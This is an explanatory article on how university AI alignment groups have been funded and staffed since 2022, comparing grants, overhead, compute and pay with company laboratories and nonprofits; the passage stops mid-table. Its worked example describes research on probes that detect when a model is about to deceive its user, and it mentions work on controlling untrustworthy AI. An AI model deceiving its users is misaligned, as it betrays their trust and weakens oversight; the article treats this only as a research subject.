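# Funding and compute for university AI alignment groups since 2022

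## What university alignment groups do and how they are paid for

University AI alignment groups are small research teams, usually a professor with some doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, that study how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. Safety teams at the companies that build the most capable AI systems do similar work, as do independent nonprofits funded mainly by donations. Since ChatGPT brought AI to a mass public at the end of 2022, people in the field have argued over whether the university groups have enough money, computing power and access to the strongest models to do useful work.

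### Alignment and AI safety

Alignment research aims to get AI systems, including ones more capable than today's, to do what people intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes alignment as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. It adds that the intentions may be the developer's, the user's or those of society as a whole, and that these can conflict.

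AI safety research is a wider category than alignment. It includes robustness (whether a system behaves safely in many circumstances, including under attack), interpretability (whether people can understand a model's inner workings) and the prevention of misuse. Some counts add fairness and privacy. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) defines the field as technical research that makes AI more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful. It lists four areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling systems after their release, and preparing society for the failures that happen anyway. The last area includes screening commercial orders for synthetic DNA, which few people would call alignment.

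The definition used can change a count severalfold. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), an early survey of budgets, covered only organisations that explicitly worked to reduce existential risk from machine superintelligence. It left out mainstream computer science research on verification and transparency, some of which a broader count would include.

### An example project and the terms it needs

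A modern AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training gradually adjusts until the model performs well. Frontier models are the most capable models at a given date, and companies build almost all of them. Most of these companies keep the weights secret and sell access to the model over the internet. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run, inspect and modify. In July 2026, Casper and Mindermann estimated that the best open-weight models were 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the capability.

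Suppose a doctoral student wants to know whether a model's internal activity can reveal that it is about to deceive its user. Open Philanthropy's 2025 *Request for Proposals*, a call for technical safety research from the field's largest donor, listed this type of work under "activation monitoring". The student downloads an open-weight model and writes several thousand prompts, half of which lead the model to answer honestly and half to mislead. As the model answers, the student records its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. The student then trains a probe, a simple classifier that computes a score σ(*w*·*h* + *b*) from the list of activations *h*, where *w* and *b* are values fitted to the labelled examples and σ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. A score near 1 means the answer is probably deceptive. The main test is whether the probe detects kinds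 of deception that were absent from the training examples, and how it compares with a monitor that reads only the model's written answers.

This project needs white-box access, the ability to read and change a model's weights and internal activity, while the rival monitor needs only black-box access, the ability to send inputs and read outputs. Plenty of safety research needs only black-box access; Open Philanthropy's list included work on whether models have stable preferences and which rules they will break. But a student with only black-box access to a frontier model cannot build the probe for it, and has to argue that a result from a weaker open-weight model also applies to the frontier model.

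A group also needs compute, the processing power used to train, run or study a model. Most AI computing runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations in parallel. Researchers usually measure an experiment's compute use in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one chip used for one hour. If a student keeps four GPUs busy for ten days, the experiment takes 4 × 10 × 24 = 960 GPU-hours. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, that comes to $2,880, much less than the cost of supporting the student for a year. Training a large model from scratch would cost far more, as would repeating the experiment across dozens of large models.

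### How a university group gets its money

Professors pay for this work mostly with grants. A professor writes a proposal, the funder's reviewers rank it against others, and if the proposal is chosen, the university receives and manages the money. The grant covers students' stipends and tuition, the salaries of postdoctoral researchers (people with a doctorate on fixed-term research contracts), equipment and travel. It also covers overhead, the university's charge for shared resources such as buildings, data networks and administrative staff.

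A university's quoted overhead rate is a percentage of certain research costs, not of the whole grant. The Association of American Universities (AAU), which represents leading research universities and so has an interest in the matter, works through a sample medical research budget in its *Frequently Asked Questions about Facilities and Administrative (F&A) Costs*. The research costs $445,000, of which $115,000 goes to postdoctoral researchers and graduate students. The university's overhead rate is 50 percent, but it applies to only $365,000 because federal rules exclude equipment and tuition. Overhead is therefore $182,500 and the whole grant is $627,500, so overhead is 29 percent of the total. The normal range is 25 to 33 percent. An alignment group needs fewer technicians and laboratory supplies, but the same method applies, so a group that buys GPUs as equipment pays no overhead on them.

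In the United States, the federal government is the main funder. According to the AAU, it supplied 55 percent of academic research spending across all fields in fiscal year 2024, while universities put in about a quarter from their own funds and foundations 6 percent. The National Science Foundation (NSF) is the central agency for computer science. In its 2027 budget request, NSF estimated that its average research grant in fiscal year 2025 ran for three years at $192,400 a year, and that 18 percent of proposals succeeded. After overhead at the usual share, roughly $130,000 to $145,000 a year remains, which is not much more than the sample budget's total for students and postdoctoral researchers alone. In the United Kingdom, the research councils normally pay 80 percent of their estimate of a project's full cost, and the university pays the rest.

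Alignment is unusual in having a few private donors who care about it in particular, and their terms differ from the government's. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, offered grants of $50,000 to $5 million in its 2025 call. Single projects would typically run for six months to two years. Applicants could ask for cloud computing and paid access to frontier models, and new professors could ask for a package to start a laboratory. Coefficient Giving's *Policy on Indirect Costs* limits a university's overhead to 10 percent of direct costs. If such a donor paid for the AAU's sample project, the university would receive at most $44,500 in overhead, compared with $182,500 from the government. More of the donor's money would therefore go to the research team, but the university would have to find up to $138,000 elsewhere. The true gap is probably smaller, because foundations often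 accept as direct costs some items that federal rules class as overhead.

That federal rate is under dispute. *President’s FY27 Budget Request Slashes Funding for Federal Science Agencies, Again* (2026), from FABBS, a federation of behavioural and brain science societies, reported that the administration was again seeking to cap the rate at 15 percent, after Congress had rejected a cap the year before.

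An American doctorate in computer science commonly takes five years or more. NSF's awards for early-career faculty last five years, but its average grant lasts three and a donor's project grant may last only one, so a professor who takes on a student often has to win a second or third grant before that student finishes. At an 18 percent success rate, a professor with average luck writes five or six proposals for each award, so even the leader of a group that has funding can spend much of the year raising more. In *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, Allen and Taufer (2026) point out that overhead payments do not reimburse the effort spent on failed proposals, and that professors at universities with few administrators also do the administrative work.

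Delays inside the university make the cycle worse. The 2017 survey of budgets estimated that a grant usually took several months to get through university bureaucracies, and it assumed that academics with grants awarded in 2015 spent none of the money that year. It also warned of a funding cliff in 2018, when a whole round of academic grants would end.

### Company laboratories and nonprofits

A company pays for its laboratory from revenue and investors' capital. Managers choose the projects and assign people and chips to them. The chips are generally in computing clusters that the company owns or rents on long contracts. Safety researchers may have to compete with product teams for those chips, but they do not wait a year for an outside panel to judge a proposal. They also have white-box access to their employer's frontier models. *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (Klyman,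 Bao and colleagues, 2024) argued that the traditional model of one professor with a small team of graduate students could not match the pace and scale of industry research, and put the companies' advantage in compute at more than a thousandfold. The paper was about building frontier systems, though, which the deception probe above does not require.

Nonprofits, like university groups, depend on gifts, but the gifts often take a different form. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call offered existing nonprofits general support, which is money for the organisation as a whole, while the category it designed specifically for academics was the start-up package for a new laboratory. General support lets a director hire staff, rent compute or change plans without going back to the donor. Nonprofits also avoid the large shared overhead of a university with hospitals and chemistry buildings, but they still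 have to pay for rent, accountants and lawyers. The MacArthur Foundation's *Indirect Cost Policy* acknowledges that nonprofits have indirect costs of this kind. Some donors cover indirect costs more generously for nonprofits than for universities. The Hewlett Foundation's *A step toward supporting the true cost of nonprofits’ work*, for example, set no fixed limit for American nonprofits and a presumed rate of 10 percent for universities.

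### The position at the end of 2022

Academic alignment research was a small field in late 2022. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, led by Stuart Russell, had existed since 2016, and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford was older. Younger professors led groups at Berkeley, MIT, Cambridge and New York University, among others. Much of the money specifically for alignment came from a handful of donors, above all Open Philanthropy, with smaller sums from funds such as the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund. Two events that November changed the field's prospects. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt, which also ended a new foundation that had become a major donor that year. On November 30, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which led to a surge of investment in AI companies and of public interest in AI's risks.

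### Shortfalls and shares

Complaints that universities have since fallen behind conflate three claims. An absolute shortfall means a group has too little money, compute or access for research it could otherwise do. A relative shortfall means it has less than laboratories or nonprofits doing comparable work, even if its own resources are growing. A falling share means only that the group accounts for a smaller part of the field's total.

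A university group's budget can grow while its share of the field's funding shrinks. Suppose a group starts as one of ten organisations, each with $1 million a year. Some years later its budget has doubled to $2 million, but the field's total has quadrupled to $40 million, so the group's share has halved from 10% to 5%. That total could be divided equally among twenty organisations, or it could include one company laboratory with $29 million and nine small organisations with $1 million each, alongside the university group.

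| | Group's budget | Whole field | Group's share | Largest other organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $1m | $10m | 10% | $1m |
| Later, twenty equals | $2m | $40m | 5% | $2m |
| Later, one giant | $2m | $40m | 5% | $29m |

The group has no relative shortfall among twenty equals, even though its share has fallen, but it has a large one beside one giant. In either case, whether it has an absolute shortfall depends on what its research costs. If its experiments need $1.5 million a year, it can run them all, even beside the giant. But if models have grown so much that answering the same questions now costs $3 million, it cannot afford to, even though its budget has doubled.

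In the field's early years, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit, about doubled its spending while its share of the total fell from around half to a little over a quarter. According to the 2017 survey, the field spent $1.75 million in 2014, split roughly evenly between the nonprofit and the Future of Humanity Institute. In 2016 the total was about $6.6 million across more than 50 organisations, and the nonprofit's budget was $1.75 million.

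Spending shares can also be a misleading measure of effort, since the same researcher costs more at some organizations than at others. The survey estimated that a researcher who left a lightly funded nonprofit for OpenAI would add roughly ten times as much to the field's recorded spending, without necessarily contributing ten times as much to safety. Such a move lowers universities' share of spending even if they lose no researchers or funding.

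## Three views of whether university groups were short of resources

Almost everyone in this debate accepts that AI companies have far more money and computing power than universities, but people disagree about how much that matters. Some think universities have fallen behind, and that independent scrutiny of AI companies is weakening as a result. Others reply that academic safety work is large and growing, and that the usual counts miss most of it. A third group doubts that money and computing power were ever the main obstacle, and instead blames a shortage of experienced people, a belief that university work is less relevant, or the lack of access to companies' models.

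### Universities were left behind

*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed version of the argument about outside scrutiny. As large models became more expensive to train, university teams lost ground in the topics that need the most computing and turned to studying models that companies had released. By 2021, for example, about 3 percent of papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, investigated or ran experiments on BERT models, a type of language model that Google first released in 2018. Companies therefore influence what academics study through their choice of which models to release, and outsiders have difficulty testing a company's best model if it is withheld.

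This would matter less if companies examined their own systems thoroughly, but Besiroglu and colleagues doubt that companies have enough reason to. Customers cannot easily judge AI's risks, so they do little to reward safer products, and regulators who understand the risks poorly struggle to write good rules. Some harms, such as a general loss of trust in what people read online, fall on society rather than on the company. Companies may also gain more from reaching the market first than from testing carefully. Academics, especially those with tenure, can criticise a product without risking their jobs. A Google employee reportedly lost their job for co-writing a critical 2021 paper on large language models.

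Academics also share more of their work. Among NeurIPS papers that introduced new models, Besiroglu and colleagues found that 81 percent of all-academic teams released their code, and estimated that the share was about 32 percentage points lower for all-company teams. That estimate is based on only 94 papers, and releasing code is not the same as scrutiny, which the study did not measure directly. Besiroglu and colleagues also accept that companies can do some kinds of testing better, because they see how a system behaves with real users at scale. The BERT example also shows that academics can intensively study a model they could not have afforded to train if a company releases the weights, as Google did.

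Klyman and colleagues, writing for Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, describe a vicious circle in which universities that lack computing also lose staff, because researchers go where they can run larger experiments. Students then have a strong reason to join a company, because they can learn how frontier systems work only inside one. The group also worries that technology companies lobby heavily in Washington, and argues that better-funded academics could act as "a more neutral arbiter" of AI's benefits and drawbacks. It has a stake in this argument, since it is asking for public money for institutions like Stanford.

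Chandar and Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, made a similar case after colleagues at Stanford and the University of Texas left academic posts. They point out that company researchers use models months ahead of anything the public can try. If nearly everyone who understands the newest systems works for the companies that build them, society may lack the expertise to govern those systems. An expert interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) complained that people defer to companies because they supposedly employ the best scientists, even though the companies have a business interest in making their models look robust.

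Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, made a broader claim in the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2025), calling alignment "one of the most urgent and under-resourced challenges of our time". He was comparing the whole field's progress with the pace of AI development, not universities with companies. By his standard, university groups could receive more money every year and still have too little. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, offers free computing on its *Compute Cluster* page, where it says that large models are so expensive and cumbersome to run that "many non-industry researchers are unable to pursue advanced AI safety research". In the terms used earlier, that is an absolute shortfall, whereas most of the Stanford group's complaint is about a relative one.

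### The case for funders independent of industry

Some people care about where the money comes from as well as how much there is. In *The case for independent AI safety funding*, the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, a nonprofit that launched in December 2023, gave four reasons for wanting funders outside the AI industry.

Its first reason is that companies' incentives may lead them to play down serious risks or prefer safety measures that also improve their finances. Its second is that some safety researchers should work outside the companies as a check on them, because outsiders "may be more comfortable voicing dissent with lab orthodoxy". Third, companies choose research that suits their strengths, such as testing large models for dangerous abilities, and neglect alignment theory, adversarial robustness and interpretability work on small models. Finally, companies fund established researchers but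 do little to train newcomers.

The claim about neglected topics is harder to assess than the others, because critics of industry disagree about what it neglects. According to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), corporate research concentrates on alignment and testing before release, and pays less attention to problems that appear in use, such as bias. Companies can also be neglecting alignment theory if they do a great deal of practical alignment work on their own models and little theory. But people concerned about bias would want a university to spend a grant differently from people concerned about alignment theory.

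The ARM Fund's example of industry money was the AI Safety Fund, which has more than $10 million. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, its backers include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropies. A separate organisation, the Meridian Institute, administered the fund at first. The Forum, which is the companies' own industry body, has managed it directly since Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The fund still pays for research by outsiders.

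The Long-Term Future Fund makes a similar appeal in *a qualitative case for ltff filling critical ecosystem gaps*, presenting itself as a counterweight to AI companies' influence. The two appeals are hardly independent, since the ARM Fund's team also made grants for the Long-Term Future Fund. One of those grants, listed in the ARM Fund's *Reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI*, was start-up money for computing at David Krueger's alignment group in Cambridge.

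Private donors may not be fully independent of industry either. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, two of the largest safety donors, have much of their wealth invested in AI. Tallinn also contributed to the industry-run fund. Such donors have no product to protect and can fund criticism that a company would not. But a fall in AI share prices could shrink company budgets and donations at the same time, and a university group that depended on both would have little other funding.

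### Academic safety work was undercounted

In 2017 the careers organisation 80,000 Hours estimated that fewer than 100 people worldwide were working on how to make AI safe. Gavin Leech, then a doctoral student, argued in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020) that figures like this left out most of the relevant research. Leech compared the dedicated safety community (nonprofits, independent researchers, university centres such as Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and the safety teams at DeepMind and OpenAI) with everyone else in academic computer science whose work might help.

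He began with a rough count of 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI. He then estimated the share of their work that was relevant to controlling very advanced AI:

*SR* = (*C* × *CS* × *SL*) + (*S* × *SL*)

*C* is the share of academic AI work that tries to make systems more capable, and *S* is the share that tries to make current systems safe. *CS* is the share of capability work that also helps with current safety, and *SL* is the share of current safety work that also helps with the long-term problem. Multiplying *SR* by the number of academics gives the size of the hidden workforce. Because these people mostly had other aims, Leech counted their work as 80 percent less effective than dedicated work.

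An example with invented values shows how a tiny relevant share of a huge field can match a small field. Suppose *C* is 90 percent, *S* and *CS* are 5 percent each, and *SL* is 10 percent. Then *SR* is 0.0045 + 0.005 = 0.0095, or just under 1 percent. Out of 90,000 academics, that is the equivalent of 855 people, or 171 after the 80 percent discount. In Leech's sources, counts of the dedicated community ranged from 37 full-time contributors to a specialist forum to an unreliable raw list of 778, with another count of about 110 researchers who published in 2019.

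As a check, Leech looked for academic work that had already proved useful. He listed inverse reinforcement learning (inferring what someone wants from how they behave), adversarial training (training a model on inputs designed to fool it) and several theoretical models of ideal agents. He also pointed to Stanford's Center for AI Safety, which worked on many relevant topics without mentioning alignment. He was confident that the academic contribution was notable but had little confidence in the particular numbers, which are now historical. He did not think the result made AI safety a low priority, because the whole field was still tiny compared with investment in making AI more capable.

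The sharpest objection in the comments came from Buck Shlegeris, who later ran the nonprofit Redwood Research. He thought alignment probably needed focused attention, and that people trying to do something else would rarely help with its core problems. He gave roughly 30 percent weight to Leech being about right, but his own guess was that the dedicated community did about 70 percent of the work, weighted by value. In the invented example, if the 110 dedicated researchers do 70 percent of the work, the 855 academics are equivalent to about 47 dedicated researchers, a discount of about 94 percent instead of 80. Another commenter thought that a researcher's lack of interest in the long-term problem might reduce the useful work by 10 percent or by 98 percent. At 98 percent, the academics would be equivalent to only 17 dedicated researchers.

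Shlegeris also noted that Leech had listed nine academic contributions from two decades, and two from the dedicated community in a single year that seemed more important. Leech replied that he had listed only the nine he had come across, and that someone who knew more about AI would find more. He agreed that weighting work by value was better than counting people, which he had done because it was easier. Shlegeris doubted that senior academics had much useful advice on long-term alignment. Leech answered that he had assumed general AI research skills would transfer fairly well, and that this might be another reason they disagreed. Leech later reviewed the post and judged that its numbers were wrong but its argument was sound.

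Even if Leech was right, his estimate does not show that university alignment groups had enough money. To avoid counting anyone twice, he placed those groups in the dedicated community, about a third of whose work he thought took place at universities. His hidden workforce consisted of their university colleagues outside that community. He also predicted that, as AI improved, ordinary academic motives such as prestige and the wish to follow leading researchers would draw many more people into safety, until they outnumbered the dedicated community. This prediction is the part of his argument most relevant to the years after 2022.

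Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, made a related argument from published research. They searched two databases for AI papers on safety, robustness or alignment, added influential work by following citations, and screened about 2,800 papers down to 383. They found "a vast array of concrete safety work" on current systems, and argued that treating safety as mainly a matter of existential risk excludes the people who do this work. The most common concern in their sample was noisy or unusual data, and the least common was undesirable behaviour, which includes research on whether an AI system would let people correct it. The sample therefore suggests a thriving academic field if all of it is counted, but alignment in the narrow sense is only a small part.

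The search was also out of date by publication, since it stopped in November 2023, and it left out most work that had not been peer-reviewed. Such gaps are hard to fill. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, a survey that Leech helped to produce, described academic work as "unindexed and hard to discover". His team searched conference papers for such work, and Leech later reported finding some that was underappreciated, "but less than I hoped". This is a modest point against his earlier argument.

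### Money and computing were not the main limit

In *Resource Democratization*, Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues (2024) surveyed American AI researchers and concluded that more of them were held back by a lack of skilled people or data than by a lack of computing. They warned policymakers that a subsidy meant to reduce inequality could increase it, because heavy users of computing were the most worried about getting enough and would probably be the first to claim any new public supply. One respondent described "intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things", and saw several lifetimes' worth of them. Another complained that reviewers rejected papers for having too few experiments when a lack of computing was the reason.

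The survey took place in 2022, before ChatGPT, and covered AI research in general. It can also miss shortages that shape which questions researchers choose. Someone who avoids questions that need a lot of computing from the start never has to abandon a project for lack of it, and so may report no problem. This avoidance could be a sensible division of labour or a loss the survey doesn't capture, depending on how important the avoided questions are.

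If people are the bottleneck, experienced supervisors are harder to find than students. Transformer's late 2025 article *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes safety as a very popular topic among computer science students, and quotes Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, as saying "Academia is not hurting for students". Leech had described the dedicated community as short of people who could train juniors, and saw such training as one of academia's advantages. *The role of academia in AI safety* makes the same point about mentoring, and adds that having to publish forces researchers to make vague problems concrete. But a professor can supervise only so many students, and money alone does not quickly produce more professors who know the subject.

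Krueger, who had since moved to the University of Montreal, emphasised access and perceived relevance. He told Transformer that many researchers feel they must join a company to work on the best models, although some company employees have little more access than academics do. Without that access, he said, "It feels like the work you're doing is less relevant". A larger grant would do little to change this feeling, but access to a frontier model might help a lot. Slow publication is another difficulty. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, said even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he considered far too slow for frontier research.

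Universities have compensating strengths. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through the company's papers for unflattering implications, and that researchers avoided projects they did not expect to be able to publish. University researchers have more freedom, which makes them well suited to criticism. The ARM Fund thinks that academics and small nonprofits are also better placed to explore new methods, some of which companies have later adopted. The British government applied similar reasoning to AI research in general in June 2026, when it gave £60 million to laboratories at Oxford and University College London. According to Saran (2026), in *Oxford and UCL labs receive £60m AI funding boost*, the government recognised that it could not match big technology companies' spending on computing.

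### Where the views agree and where they part

The three views are largely compatible. Most academic safety papers do not need a frontier model, so their number can grow while the computing gap between universities and companies widens. A university group can publish more interpretability papers on small open-weight models, fall further behind a company's safety team in computing, and still name supervision as its main problem. The gap can even contribute to the growth in papers, if researchers crowd into cheap topics because they cannot afford expensive ones. Allen and Taufer likewise observe that some computing research still needs only modest resources, even though industry holds much of the most advanced capacity.

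The ARM Fund partly holds two of these views, since it wants more money for academics and also believes that they excel at work on small models and theory. Besiroglu and colleagues want more computing for universities, but mainly for safety, interpretability and other research that companies are likely to neglect. They do not expect universities to match industry in every area.

The remaining disagreements turn largely on questions of fact:

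| Question | Answer that supports "left behind" | Answer that weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| How did university groups' money, pay and staffing change compared with those of companies and nonprofits? | They fell behind and lost people they needed | They kept pace, or kept the people they needed |
| Did safety donors pass over universities? | Most new money went to nonprofits | University grants grew too, or few academics applied |
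| Did governments make up the difference? | Public grants were small, late or aimed at other topics | Public grants reached alignment groups in useful amounts |
| Does a lack of computing stop alignment projects? | Groups drop or avoid important experiments | Most important experiments are affordable |
| Do findings from open-weight models hold for frontier models? | Often not, so outsiders need white-box access to the frontier | Usually, so outsiders can work with what they have |
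| Do shared computing facilities reach safety researchers? | They are too small or too hard to use | Groups get what they ask for |
| What kind of academic safety research grew? | Mainly topics far from alignment | Alignment research itself |

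## Money, pay and staff compared with laboratories and nonprofits

Donations for AI safety grew severalfold between 2024 and 2026, and nonprofits received several of the largest grants. Nobody publishes a funding total for university groups, so the claim that they fell behind rests on partial evidence about donors, staff numbers, pay and where people took jobs.

### What donors gave

Stephen McAleese, who has estimated the size of the AI safety field since 2022, updated his overview of its funding in January 2025. He added up the AI safety grants listed in the main donors' databases. He defined AI safety narrowly, as research to reduce risks from advanced AI, including existential ones, and excluded work on fairness, privacy or jobs. For 2024 he found $63.6 million from Open Philanthropy, $13.2 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $4 million from the Long-Term Future Fund. Other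 sources, including two funds that AI companies had set up to pay for research by outsiders, which gave about $13 million, brought the total to $111.2 million.

This total leaves out most of what universities and companies spend. It includes a $10 million NSF programme but no other public grants to academics, and nothing for the companies' own safety teams. McAleese separately estimated that four companies spent about $32 million a year on safety. He multiplied the size of each safety team by an average salary, then doubled the result to cover offices, computing and other costs. His separate estimates for academia ranged from $220,000 to $64 million a year, with a best guess of about $1 million. The low figure counted only academics in the effective altruism movement, which is close to many of the donors, and the high figure included others. University groups had more to spend than his best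 guess, because it excluded donors' grants to groups such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which he counted under the donors.

The sums have since grown much larger. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest that the online funding platform Manifund last updated on November 1, covers thirteen funders. Its figures add up to about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026.

| Funder | 2024 (McAleese) | 2025 (Manifund) | 2026, expected (Manifund) |
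|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy | $63.6m | $409m | $1bn |
| OpenAI Foundation | not listed | $0 | $250m |
| Longview Philanthropy | not listed | $60m | $200m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $13.2m | $35m | $64m |
| Schmidt Sciences | not listed | $10m | $20m |
| Long-Term Future Fund and its successor | $4m | $1.2m | $4m |
| All funders in each source | $111.2m | about $566m | about $1.85bn |

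The table overstates the growth because the figures from its two sources cover different things. Manifund's 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving is the total from two of Coefficient's funds, and the $1 billion for 2026 is a planned allocation to catastrophic risks in general. Coefficient's own figure for technical safety, security and building up the field in 2025 was $351 million. That is still more than five times what McAleese found for 2024, though the categories may not match. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's own totals rose from $41 million in 2024 to $64 million in 2026, with a dip in between, which is much less than the almost fivefold rise in the table.

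Some of the 2026 money also appears twice. One of the thirteen funders, Lightcone Commons, distributes money from Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, who also fund the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round. Other figures are hopes or guesses. Longview's $200 million comes from a hiring page it has since taken down, and the OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its AI safety grants by November.

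Other errors make estimates too low. Coefficient announced a $160 million grant to an organisation called Resolution in July 2026, but its public database does not include the grant. That grant is larger than McAleese's total for all of 2024, and anyone who relied on the database, as he did, would miss it.

Manifund describes only one of these thirteen donors, Schmidt Sciences, as concentrating on academic research. Schmidt Sciences is the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, and it accounts for about 1 percent of the expected 2026 money. Universities' share must be higher, since Coefficient and others also fund professors. But individual nonprofits now receive sums that few professors could expect. Coefficient gave Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on controlling untrustworthy AI systems, more than $70 million over two years. At $35 million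 a year, that equals about 180 average NSF research grants. FAR.AI, another research nonprofit, announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that it had won over $30 million in commitments during 2025. Schmidt Sciences, despite its academic focus, was among FAR.AI's main backers.

### Why no sound total exists by sector

Comparing the sectors properly requires knowing what companies spend on safety, which they seldom publish. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, grades the leading companies and sends them a voluntary survey. In July 2025, four of the seven companies did not respond, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to the institute's *FLI AI Safety Index Survey Engagement* (2025). In December 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that five of eight had answered the next round. The survey in the institute's *AI Safety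 Index Summer 2026* (2026) has nine questions on safety practices, frameworks and teams. The answers can show how a company organises its safety work, but they are a poor substitute for audited accounts.

The companies are now so large that a small error in estimating their spending would exceed all the other funding in this comparison. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's stock market filing, put Anthropic's cash at $131 billion and its commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion. Spending a tenth of 1 percent of that cash on safety in a year would put Anthropic ahead of all the funders in McAleese's 2024 total combined.

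Even a company willing to publish its alignment spending would have to decide what to include. Training a chatbot to follow instructions is alignment work, but it also makes the product easier to sell. Universities have a similar problem. They pay professors partly to teach, and a government grant for reliable machine learning may fund a student's alignment thesis without ever mentioning alignment. Depending on how broadly alignment is defined, a university's total might exclude that grant or include a whole department.

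Donors' records aren't enough to calculate a sector total, because they show who gave the money but not always who finally spent it. In 2025 Coefficient gave $25.6 million over three years to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that has since begun making its own grants. Adding the two organisations' grants together would count some dollars twice. To get an accurate total, someone would have to trace each dollar to the group that did the research, and nobody has done this.

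### Counting people

Staff numbers are easier to find than budgets. McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) lists organisations doing technical safety work and estimates the staff of each in full-time equivalents. The list covers interpretability, security and testing for dangerous abilities as well as alignment. The active organisations had an estimated 604 staff in September 2025, about twice the roughly 300 he estimated for the whole technical field in 2022.

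University groups and centres have about 131 of the 604, or 22 percent. The largest are Stanford's Center for AI Safety with 20, David Krueger's group with 15 and David Bau's interpretability group with 12. Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have 90 between them. Government bodies have about 50, almost all at the UK's AI Security Institute. The other 330 or so work mostly at nonprofits, training programmes and start-ups.

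Thirty of the organisations in the table date from 2023 or later, and the great majority of these are outside universities. Together the thirty employ 243 people. Only one is clearly a professor's research group, Shi Feng's three-person group at George Washington University. Two university groups also closed in 2024, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Sam Bowman's Alignment Research Group at New York University, which McAleese puts at 15 people in total. This is the best evidence in the table for the view that universities fell behind, but it is weaker than it looks because a university can expand by adding students to an existing group, which creates no new organisation. The table cannot show such growth, since McAleese assumed that each organisation had always been its 2025 size.

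McAleese also probably missed many academics. A reader who works on technical safety at a university objected that he had counted people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, while some academics work almost entirely on safety without using the label. The reader suggested looking at Chinese research institutes and American centres for "responsible AI". McAleese agreed that the count was only a proxy. He had searched for organisations with Google and an AI research tool, then looked at their websites and made what he called an intuitive guess at the number of staff.

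The company figures look too low as well. One commenter on the analysis thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, rather than the 30 listed in the table, and McAleese accepted that he might have underestimated both DeepMind and Anthropic. Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg columnist, later counted about 373 full-time safety staff at four AI companies, including some 200 at OpenAI, where McAleese had found 15. Olson probably used a broader definition, and hiring may explain part of the difference.

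Because of these disagreements, the universities' share of people in the field can only be estimated within a rough range. If Olson's 373 replaces McAleese's 90 and nothing else changes, universities employ about one in seven. If McAleese was right about companies but missed half of the university researchers, they employ more than a third. This range is too wide to check whether their share has risen or fallen by a few points since 2022.

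### What $1 million buys

Students cost far less than company researchers, so universities look smaller when compared by budget than by headcount. In figures from 2024, Klyman and colleagues put the average pay of an American computer science professor at $113,000 a year, and the total compensation of a research scientist at a company such as Meta at $335,000. The gap is probably smaller for professors at Berkeley or MIT, who are likely to earn more than average, and may be larger for well-known safety researchers.

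A $1 million federal grant to a university leaves $710,000 for research if overhead takes 29 percent of the grant, as in the sample budget described earlier. The same amount from a donor that limits overhead to 10 percent of direct costs leaves $909,000.

Two public programmes indicate what a doctoral student costs. According to McAleese's funding overview, NSF's graduate fellowships support about 2,000 students for $98 million, or $49,000 each. This understates the full cost because the fellowship pays the university a flat allowance instead of full tuition. A British programme set aside about $150 million for at least 500 four-year doctorates, or up to $75,000 per student per year. At these rates, the federal grant would pay for between 9.5 and 14.5 years of a doctoral student's work, and the donor's grant for between 12 and 18.5.

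Postdoctoral researchers cost more. They normally earn less than professors, so the average professor's salary can serve as an upper limit. With the 30 percent McAleese adds for payroll taxes and benefits, that limit is $147,000 a year. At that rate, the federal grant would pay for at least 4.8 years of a postdoctoral researcher's work, and the donor's grant for at least 6.2.

One rule of thumb for nonprofits and companies is that an employee costs about twice their salary. It is based on the tax returns of two nonprofits, where total spending was 1.6 and 3.3 times wages. Manifund lists a research fellowship at Schmidt Sciences, open to people working on alignment, that pays $160,000. By this rule, the fellow would cost $320,000 a year, so $1 million would pay for about three researcher-years. At a company, a researcher with a $335,000 salary would cost $670,000, so $1 million would pay for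 about one and a half.

| Who does the work | Assumed cost per person-year | Person-years for $1m |
|---|---|---|
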